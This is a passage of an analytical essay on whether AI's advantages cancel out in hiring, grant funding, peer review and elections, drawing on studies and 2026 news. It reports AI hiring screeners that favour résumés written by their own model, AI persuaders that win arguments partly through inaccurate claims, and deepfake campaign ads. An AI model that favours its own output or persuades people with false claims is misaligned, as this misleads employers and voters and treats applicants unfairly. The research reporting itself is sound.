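In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers with and without access, using 5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Access raised the chance that an employer would contact a worker by 0.43 percentage points. Using the tool raised it by 3.56 points, from about 7 percent. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the effect faded after two months.

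Comparing workers with and without access can't separate one group's gain from the other group's loss. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many workers employers contacted or hired overall, and about 85 percent of applications came from workers with access. If the total stayed exactly the same, workers with access gained only about 0.06 points and workers without it lost about 0.37, so the main reason to have the tool was to avoid falling behind.

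The tool also reduced the benefit of the tailoring it provided. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most, and the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51 percent. Past reviews became slightly more predictive, which favours established workers over newcomers. Most people sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. A given worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing, though people may also edit more carefully when a job suits them.

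Other evidence suggests that better letters may not help at all. *Labor market signals*, a paper accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in 2026, reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The paper explains that AI mostly improved standard passages, which had little influence on recruiters.

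### More applications for the same jobs

AI also makes it easier to apply for more jobs. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average coding job received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the number of jobs posted each month hardly changed. An application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. Most of the growth came from more people applying, rather than from the same people sending more applications.

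The time saved on each letter did not reduce the total time workers spent applying for a job. They used to spend an average of 1.47 minutes each reading a job post and writing a letter, or about 43 minutes per job across all applicants. In 2024 they spent 1.08 minutes each, but with 63 applicants the total was about 68 minutes. The comparison is rough because the website could not time every application and the 2024 average covers only part of the later period. Still, signalling clearly took little time to begin with, at under an hour of work in total for a job that paid about $113, so there was little waste for AI to eliminate.

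Ordinary employers report similar growth. Axios (2026) cites data from the recruiting firm Ashby showing about 291 applications for each hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. The UK's Institute of Student Employers counted 140 applications for each graduate vacancy in 2025, the most since its records began in 1991. Fortune (2025) reports that applications through LinkedIn rose more than 45 percent in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025.

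These figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused, since applications per vacancy also rise when jobs are scarce. SAP, which sells recruiting software, found that applicants per early-career opening had doubled since 2021, but attributed part of the rise to the economy. The Freelancer.com figures are better evidence because the number of jobs was steady, although more people may have been looking for work online for reasons unrelated to AI.

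### When AI makes an application more informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of an application letter as the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, a boost from AI and random noise. The employer sees only the total. If AI gave everyone the same boost, the employer could subtract it, and letters would be as informative as before. But if the boost varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, it adds noise and makes letters less informative.

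Let *n*, *b* and *v* be the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and let *k* be the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive when experts gain more from AI. Without AI, a letter explains a fraction *n*/(*n* + *v*) of the differences in expertise. With AI, the fraction is

(*n* + *k*)² / [*n*(*n* + *b* + 2*k* + *v*)].

Take *n* = *v* = 1 and *b* = 2. A letter explains half of the differences without AI. With AI it explains only a quarter if the boost has nothing to do with expertise. It explains more than half only if *k* is above about 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. It isn't enough for experts to benefit slightly more than novices. (In principle, AI could also help if it favoured novices so strongly that a bad letter became the mark of an expert, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely.)

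They tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged which writers were experts. These judges made 4 to 9 percent more errors when the writers had used ChatGPT, and became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check.

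Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT made the judgments more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts could direct ChatGPT better than novices because they knew their field's English terms. That advantage may have shrunk as AI has improved in other languages. The experimenters also told the judges which texts ChatGPT had helped with, which real employers seldom know.

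Employers can try to choose tests in which experts gain more from AI than beginners do. Fradkin's example is a data analysis done at home, where there is almost no limit to how good the work can be and a skilled analyst can get much more out of AI. Such tests will be harder to find if AI becomes able to do the whole analysis well by itself. Galdin's suggestions, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, include live tests and hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. These are harder to fake, but they take far more of an employer's time than reading a letter.

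### AI screeners that prefer AI writing

Many employers have responded to the flood of applications by using AI to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI tools were common, then asked the models to choose between versions. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

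This advantage is purely positional, because it does not depend on any difference in qualifications. In the *Labor market signals* experiments, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people, but an AI screener with the bias Xu and colleagues found would score those letters lower. Employers who use AI to screen applications therefore give applicants a stronger reason to use AI to write them.

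Xu and colleagues reduced the models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17 to 63 percent, either by telling them to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the bias in current screening systems is uncertain.

### An AI interviewer that improved hiring

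The best evidence against full cancellation comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and test scores and decided whom to hire.

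| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered the required topics thoroughly | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to stay at least a month. The extra hires should have done worse if recruiters had simply been more lenient towards interviews they had not conducted themselves. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new workers were no less productive. They attribute the improvement to consistency, since the AI asked its questions in much the same way every time while human interviewers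 varied.

In the payoff table's terms, much of this gain is new value, *g*. The recruiters judged whether each applicant was good enough instead of ranking applicants for a single place, so an offer to one person did not directly take an offer away from another. If rival recruitment companies used the same AI, most of the benefit should remain, although some of these hires might otherwise have gone to a competitor.

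The result may not carry over to every kind of job, since these were entry-level positions, and a month is a short time. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended. Applicants differ in their attitudes to AI interviews. When the experiment let them choose, 78 percent chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than the rest. But Axios cites survey data in which 38 percent of US candidates said they had abandoned an application because it included an AI interview.

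In the experiment, human recruiters also did the judging. They took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and they gave more weight to language test scores in their decisions. So the study supports letting AI ask the questions, but it doesn't test letting AI also assess the answers, which Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe as common practice in *A Brave New World of Hiring*.

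### When no person reads either side

An applicant can now send an AI-written résumé without reading it, and the employer's AI can reject it before anyone there reads it. The résumé may contain claims the applicant never made. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which instructions to the AI and checks by people removed different kinds of unsupported content, but neither caught every subtle error. If both sides skip the checks, a false claim may go unnoticed until the interview, or until the person starts work.

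Employers soon notice a bad hire, but they see no evidence when the AI wrongly filters out a good applicant. In a survey that Axios cites, only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't filtering out qualified people. Recruiters who never read applications also lose the practice they need to notice when the system starts to reward style over substance.

Some of this loss from overlooking good applicants cancels out among employers. If their systems make different mistakes, each firm can hire good people whom its rivals rejected. But if most employers use the same model, they may all reject the same good applicants. Those applicants then miss out on many jobs, and no employer benefits from the error.

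Employers can check for such mistakes by having a recruiter judge a random sample of applications and comparing the results with the AI's. With 291 applications for each hire, a 5 percent sample would be about 15. The AI would still screen the rest, so the firm would be only slightly slower than rivals that skipped the check.

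## Admissions, research grants and peer review

A university with 2,000 places admits about 2,000 students however good their essays are, and a research funder can't award more than its budget. The recruiters in the Philippines could make an offer to anyone who seemed good enough, but here each place or grant awarded leaves less for the other applicants. If AI improves every application equally, the gains therefore cancel out, but applicants may still save or waste time, and the people who read the applications may choose better or worse.

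In 2024 Duke University responded to AI-written essays by no longer giving application essays a numerical score. Its admissions office had stopped assuming that an essay showed how well the applicant could write, though officers still read the essays to learn about the applicant. At Virginia Tech, two people used to score each essay, but for students entering in 2026 one person and an AI system did so. A second person stepped in if the two scores differed by more than two points on a 12-point scale.

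### More applications for a fixed budget

The European Research Council (ERC) gives early-career scientists Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million over five years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research in the United States. Both now turn away a much larger share of applicants, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025), Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) and NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026):

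| | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants, 2026 call | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2027 call | 7,710 | 373 (planned) | 4.8% |
| NIH project grants, 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| NIH project grants, 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

At the ERC, the extra applications explain most of the fall in the success rate. If the ERC still awarded 421 grants, the rate would be 5.5 percent. At NIH, the extra applications alone would have lowered the rate only to 17.7 percent. The drop in new awards mattered more, and it happened partly because NIH paid for more projects up front.

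AI is not the only reason for the extra applications. The ERC used to accept people two to seven years after their doctorate, and now accepts them for up to ten years. But applications had already risen by 13 and 22 percent in the two calls before the latest one, and The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for the ERC's grants to established researchers rose by 37 percent between 2024 and 2026. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports a Research on Research Institute finding that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57 percent from 2022 to 2025. One funder's rules can't explain such a widespread increase, though researchers also apply more often when money is scarce.

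With 60 percent more proposals, applicants save time as a group only if each proposal takes at least 38 percent less time than before. Reviewers have more to read either way. The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, wrote in April 2026 that its 91 panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but that some now receive more than 250. Under its 2027 programme, the ERC allows each applicant only one proposal.

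The proposals may also be getting harder to tell apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* examines the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, where only about 5 percent of proposals now score below the 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in earlier years. AI may have made weak proposals look good, but the scores would also bunch together if the proposals had really improved or reviewers had become more generous.

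In a July 2025 notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each investigator. It also refuses to consider applications if AI has "substantially developed" them or any of their sections. If NIH detects this after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case to the government's research misconduct office. Applicants may still use AI for limited tasks.

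The limit of six is easy to enforce, but according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3 percent of applicants exceeded it in 2024. The rule on AI-developed text could affect many more applicants, but it relies on AI detectors, and the notice doesn't define "substantially".

### Does AI help a proposal win?

For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every proposal that researchers at two large US universities sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025, about 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to NSF. These included rejected proposals, which funders normally keep confidential. They also analysed the public summaries of 131,000 grants that the two agencies awarded.

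They inferred AI use from the wording of each abstract. They took thousands of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and write it out again. This showed how often particular words appear in human and AI sentences. If a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of AI sentences and 3 percent of the sentences in a new batch, about 20 percent of the batch is probably AI-written. The actual method combines many words to estimate a percentage for each abstract. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another with an estimated share of around 10 to 15 percent.

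At NIH, proposals with high AI use (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use (the 25th percentile). This estimate compares proposals by the same investigator, so the difference is not just due to better scientists using more AI. Without that adjustment, however, the link is much weaker and not statistically significant.

Qian and colleagues found no significant link at NSF. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may be more inclined to reward incremental projects that are sure to yield papers. But the difference between the agencies may be due to chance, because the NSF estimate uses about half as many proposals as the NIH one and its margin of error includes an effect as large as NIH's.

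At both NSF and NIH, proposals with more signs of AI were closer to work the agency had funded the year before. Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured its average distance from the previous year's funded abstracts, and ranked the proposals from least to most distinctive. Among funded projects, going from low to high AI use lowered a project's distinctiveness rank by about 5 percentiles at NSF and 4 at NIH. Part of this difference may reflect more conventional wording rather than more conventional ideas.

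### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose a funder can support 20 percent of proposals, and those written with AI always have a success rate 4 points higher than the rest. The rates then depend on how many applicants use it:

| Share of proposals written with AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% |
| 90% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
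| 100% | 20% | – |

A researcher studying this funder would find that AI users have the same 4-point advantage over non-users whether 10, 50 or 90 percent of applicants use AI. Yet the success rate is the same when everyone uses AI as when no one does. When 10 percent use it, their success rate is 3.6 points higher than it was before anyone used AI. By the time 90 percent use it, they gain only 0.4 points, and the main reason to use AI is to avoid the 3.6-point loss that non-users now face.

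Even a perfect experiment that assigned AI to applicants at random would have this limitation, because it would compare applicants with and without AI at a single level of overall AI use. Measuring what happens when everyone uses AI requires comparing different levels of overall use, such as what the funder gets for its money before and after AI spreads.

The move towards work already funded need not cancel out in the same way. If all applicants propose safer projects, their chances stay the same but the funder has fewer unusual ideas to choose from. Qian and colleagues' measure can't show how far this has gone. It ranks proposals against others from the same year, so the average rank stays in the middle even if every proposal becomes more conventional. NIH projects with high AI use produced about 5 percent more papers than those with low use, but not a significantly larger number of highly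 cited papers.

### Is writing a proposal wasted effort?

The contest formula counts applicants' effort as waste. Myers (2024) objects in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that scientists do some of their thinking while writing proposals. He cites a 2018 survey in which scientists said 38 percent of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship.

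Myers also analysed a survey of 2,640 US professors who seek grants. They expected to spend about 7 hours a week raising funds and 20 on research. Among professors who expected similar funding, those who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan to spend significantly less on research, but those with more teaching and administration did. Myers infers that work on proposals improves projects enough to make up for the time it takes. The evidence is fairly weak because the professors were forecasting how they would spend their next five years, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey.

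Suppose ten scientists compete for a grant worth 100 to whoever wins it. By the contest formula with *r* = 1, they put effort worth 90 in total into their proposals. A lottery would award the same grant without that effort. But if 38 percent of the effort is real science, about 34 of the 90 goes into research. The contest beats the lottery if that research is worth more than 2.6 times the effort put into it. Myers thinks a ratio like this is plausible, because scientists receive only a tiny fraction of the value of their discoveries. His simple model also assumes that all the proposals are equally good, so it leaves out any benefit from picking better ones.

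AI could strengthen or weaken this argument, depending on which work it takes over. If it handles budgets and formatting, science makes up more of the applicants' remaining effort. If it drafts the research plan and science falls to 10 percent of their effort, that science has to be worth ten times the effort put into it to make up for the total.

An AI system can also improve a plan, for instance by pointing out that an experiment lacks a control group. But a scientist could ask it to do this without entering a contest, so the contest's benefit is limited to thinking that would not have happened without it. That benefit matters most for the losers, who will soon be 95 percent of ERC applicants. A scientist who spends two months working out a research plan learns something even if the ERC rejects it, and probably learns much more than one who submits an AI draft after an afternoon. Neither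 Myers nor Qian and colleagues measured what applicants learn.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Reviewers of scientific papers mostly work unpaid, and AI can write them a plausible report on a paper they haven't read. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models peer review when authors use AI to polish their papers and reviewers use it to avoid work.

The journal accepts a fixed share of papers, so authors gain nothing when they all polish their papers equally. Polish also sways only reviewers who read the paper. In Hakobyan's main example, a reviewer loses 0.08 in time and trouble by agreeing to review and gains 0.25 in reputation from a report that looks competent. With an AI report, the reviewer gains only a fraction of that 0.25, depending on how convincing the report is. While the fraction is below 0.32, an AI report isn't worth the trouble, so only conscientious people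 agree to review, and all of them read the paper. Once it reaches 0.32, everyone agrees to review, but only one in eight reads the paper.

Authors are then better off because they have less reason to polish their papers, but editors are worse off because they learn less about each paper. Reviewers don't compete with one another, so this loss comes from reviewers saving effort rather than from competition. The journal and its readers bear the loss, and they take no part in the authors' contest.

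Hakobyan concludes that the best editorial policy reverses after the collapse. Before it, accepting fewer papers helps, because fewer papers are close to a stricter cut-off and polish is less likely to decide the outcome. After it, editors should screen out AI reports, which makes polish worthwhile again, and compensate authors by accepting more papers.

This advice depends on debatable assumptions. Editors accept more papers only because Hakobyan requires that the reform leave authors no worse off. Reviewers in the model don't expect to be caught, so detection never deters them, although in reality it might. The collapse is sudden because all reviewers are equally tempted to use AI reports. It would be more gradual if some were more tempted than others. The model also assumes that AI improves only a paper's presentation. That assumption is no longer safe now that AI produces original research.

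Measurements at conferences show widespread use of AI, but by far fewer than seven reviewers in eight. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for four AI conferences, using the method that Qian and colleagues later applied to grants. Reviewers who used AI also engaged less with authors' replies, which suggests less effort. For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the detection company Pangram Labs classified about 21 percent of reviews as fully AI-generated. Some of those reviewers may have read the paper and had AI write up their notes, so these shares don't measure how many stopped reading.

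Some funders have openly let AI read applications first. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications in a British cybersecurity call before any person saw them. After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, agreed to reassess all the rejected applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

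In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six freely available models score 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a cull that used this model to reject half the applications would discard nearly a third of those that reviewers placed in the top tenth. Newer models may do better. Reviewers are also a poor standard, because their scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with one another, compared with the model's average of 0.19 with a single reviewer.

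In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, announced plans to test AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. It will also interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. The test can show whether AI agrees with past panels, but finding out which of them chose better research would be much harder, because most rejected projects probably never went ahead.

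## AI in election campaigns

Two candidates for a seat in Congress compete for a single place, whereas a scientist who misses one grant can apply for another. If AI brings each candidate 5,000 extra votes, the same candidate still wins. The positional share for candidates is therefore close to 100 percent, apart from any money and work that AI saves them. The contest model suggests that rivals will put much of that saving into more campaigning.

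Voters can gain or lose even when the candidates' gains cancel out. Better campaigns could tell voters more about what each candidate would do and get more people to vote. Both benefits could remain even if every party used the same tools.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

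| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

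The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

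If a campaign had a staff member read every reply before it went out, the AI would slow to roughly human speed and might therefore lose the advantage that made it worth using. A campaign could instead check a set of claims in advance and let the AI choose among them. The experiment didn't test that approach, and because it restricted speed and length together, it can't show how much a delay alone would matter.

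When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Campaigns therefore have a reason to save their conversations for the last weeks before a vote, when their rivals will be doing the same.

Getting people to act differs from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real petitions. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures. The extra signatures came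 mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported it.

This looks more like getting supporters to vote than winning over opponents. If two parties did it equally well, the margin between them would stay the same but more people would vote. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and the experiments did not measure turnout.

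Both teams paid participants, but a real campaign has to persuade voters to talk to it. If 1 voter in 50 agreed to a 14-minute conversation and each conversation had the full 12.9-point effect, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point. A shift that small could still decide a very close race if it carried over to votes.

### Voters' dislike of AI outreach

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The description varied at random in whether a person or an AI chatbot made the contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

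In both countries, people thought contact by AI was less acceptable, less beneficial and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. The sixth outcome, willingness to take part in the conversation, was not consistently lower with AI. People also rated open attempts to persuade worse than attempts to inform, whoever made them.

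If both parties use chatbots and lose the same amount of trust, neither gains an advantage over the other. But the harm doesn't cancel out when voters avoid campaigns altogether. A voter put off by one party's chatbot may also ignore the other party's volunteer, and then hear less from every campaign.

The participants were reacting to a description, and real conversations may make a better impression. In the fundraising part of the experiments with human persuaders, people found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than professional canvassers. It also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. People may object to the practice and still respond to it, in which case their disapproval won't stop campaigns from using it.

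### When both sides send messages

In the experiments on opinions, every persuader argued for the same side of a given issue. Such results can't show what would happen if voters also heard from an equally good AI on the other side. The invented figures below give the percentage of voters who would support candidate A in three possible worlds:

| Who sends AI messages | Equal effects offset each other | The last message wins, and B sends it | Messages have no effect |
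|---|---|---|---|
| Neither candidate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| Only B | 46 | 46 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 46 | 50 |

One-sided experiments can fill in the first three rows. They can show that messages work, but not whether opposing messages offset each other, because the two worlds in which messages work differ only in the bottom row. An election in which both candidates use AI fills in only the bottom row, where perfect cancellation looks the same as no effect. An experiment would need all four groups to distinguish the three worlds.

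In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) ran experiments in which people read arguments from one or both sides about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the effect of the arguments but did not eliminate it, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. A party with stronger arguments may therefore keep an advantage when both sides have the same AI. But people in these experiments read fixed texts, whereas an AI can answer a voter's objections and keep adding new claims.

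Evidence from real campaigns suggests that persuasion of any kind has less effect. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact and advertising by US campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

The experiments compared voters who received a campaign's message with similar voters who did not, while the rival campaign could reach both groups equally. If messages worked but offset each other, the voters who received an extra one should still have moved. They barely did, which suggests an explanation other than rival campaigns cancelling out. Either the messages gave no advantage to begin with, or voters had already heard so much that one more contact added nothing. In the second case, a campaign that stopped contacting voters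 might still lose votes.

These results are compatible with the large effects of AI conversations. Most voters in a general election can rely on party loyalty to choose a candidate, but they may have no firm view on a particular policy. Kalla and Broockman did find some persuasion when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect also faded. AI might persuade voters near election day better than a leaflet or a doorstep visit, but testing this would require measuring votes in a live campaign.

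### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total, and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads. According to an earlier count, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80 percent of the AI ads by early September and accounted for 83 percent of the spending on them.

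AI use inside the campaigns was more even. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, reported in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily. Republicans also used it to poll simulated groups of voters, which is faster and cheaper than polling real people.

Democrats had a reason not to copy the ads. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, explained in Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) that Democratic candidates risk more damage to their reputations by using a tool they want regulated. In the payoff table, their *L* was larger, so delegating could be worthwhile for Republicans but not for Democrats. Holding back also became a way to compete. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI".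 Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were presenting the Republican ads as a sign that voters couldn't trust the party.

Democrats won control of Congress. NPR reported in November 2026 that the AI ads had not swayed voters, but neither the election result nor the spending totals can establish that. If Democrats finished 4 points ahead, for example, they might have led by 5, 4 or 3 points without the ads, so the ads could have helped Republicans, had no effect or backfired, respectively.

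Unequal spending makes the comparison even harder. According to Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026), Republicans outspent Democrats by more than $400 million, over twice the two parties' combined spending on AI ads. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) cites an October estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so AI ads made up less than 2 percent of the total. Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make, but AI does not reduce the price of airtime.

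The AI ads in the midterms also can't show whether gains cancel out, because mostly only one party ran them. Gains may have canceled out in less visible work, such as research and drafting, which both parties gave to AI. If delegating that work gained each party 2 points, the result would be the same as if neither had gained anything.

Comparing many races might help, but the count of AI ads is incomplete. The Wesleyan team found ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so its list favours ads that people noticed or that sponsors labelled. If crude fakes repel voters while unnoticed ones work, a study that used this list would underestimate AI's effectiveness. A better test would show an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same message in others, and would include both races where the opponent used AI and races where the opponent didn't.

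### Unchecked messages and invented footage

Nobody has counted how many campaigns lack rules for using AI. The nearest figure comes from an online survey of 68 campaign professionals, reported in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. A third of them, or about 22 people, had no policy on which tools to use, what data to put into them or who must approve the results. Even if the sample were random, and the article doesn't describe it as such, the true share could be anywhere from about 22 to 44 percent.

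Even so, 87 percent of these professionals used AI at least several times a week, and 59 percent used it to draft copy. Three-quarters thought it would be essential to compete within the next election or two, the belief behind the cancellation argument. Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organisers, pointed out that campaigns often form quickly and close down after the race. This also weakens the usual reason to protect skills and reputation, since a campaign that expects to close after the election has little to lose from mistakes discovered later.

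Where rules exist, they may not cover everyone who works for a candidate. The Democratic National Committee lets its staff use Google's Gemini but bars them from using ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios. Eighty-two percent of Democrats in the survey of professionals named Claude as their preferred model.

Some of the harm was deliberate. Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a video in which an AI-generated Senator Jon Ossoff said, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram," which Ossoff never said. An ad from Ken Paxton's campaign in Texas showed an AI-generated Talarico repeating remarks he had really made, but in an invented scene where he appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis. The ad didn't disclose its use of AI until 20 seconds in. Raw Story reports that by October, nearly half the known AI ads showed generated versions of real politicians, and about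 70 percent had no disclaimer.

If two candidates smear each other equally well, the damage to their chances may cancel, but voters end up knowing less about both. Labeling fake footage may not undo this. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that people can keep a bad feeling about a politician even when they know the footage is fake. Another danger, according to the same article, is that politicians will dismiss real footage as fake. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that candidates will also have to spend time answering false stories instead of presenting their own ideas.

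AI could instead leave voters better informed, since it can give them far more facts than a canvasser can. But campaigns win votes by persuading people, and in the experiments inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Competing parties therefore have little reason to make their claims accurate unless opponents, journalists or courts expose the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that if both sides depend on the same AI systems, the companies behind those systems gain power over the contest because they decide which positions the systems will argue for.

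Disclosure has a similar problem, because a campaign that labels its AI messages risks the penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured, while a rival that stays silent avoids it. In the survey of professionals, only 12 percent always told voters when they had used AI, and 59 percent were at least somewhat worried about a backlash. Thirty states now require some form of disclosure. The consultants' association argues that labels can make honest ads look untrustworthy, and is lobbying for a federal law that would override the state rules and require labels only on "deceptive" AI content. A rule that covered every campaign would remove the advantage of staying silent, if someone could detect unlabelled AI ads. It would still fall more heavily on whichever party used more AI, so the parties may find it hard to agree on one.

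## Spam, fraud and content moderation: AI against AI

A fraudster wants a customer's money and the bank wants the customer to keep it, whereas two parties in an election want the same seat. "Position" here means the balance between the fraudster and the bank, which we can measure as the share of fraudulent attempts that succeed. The attacker's effort is also harmful in itself. AI leaving fraudsters no better off is not a drawback, as it would be with honest job applicants. The cancellation argument therefore matters only for the defenders and the people they protect.

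### What spam cost and what it earned

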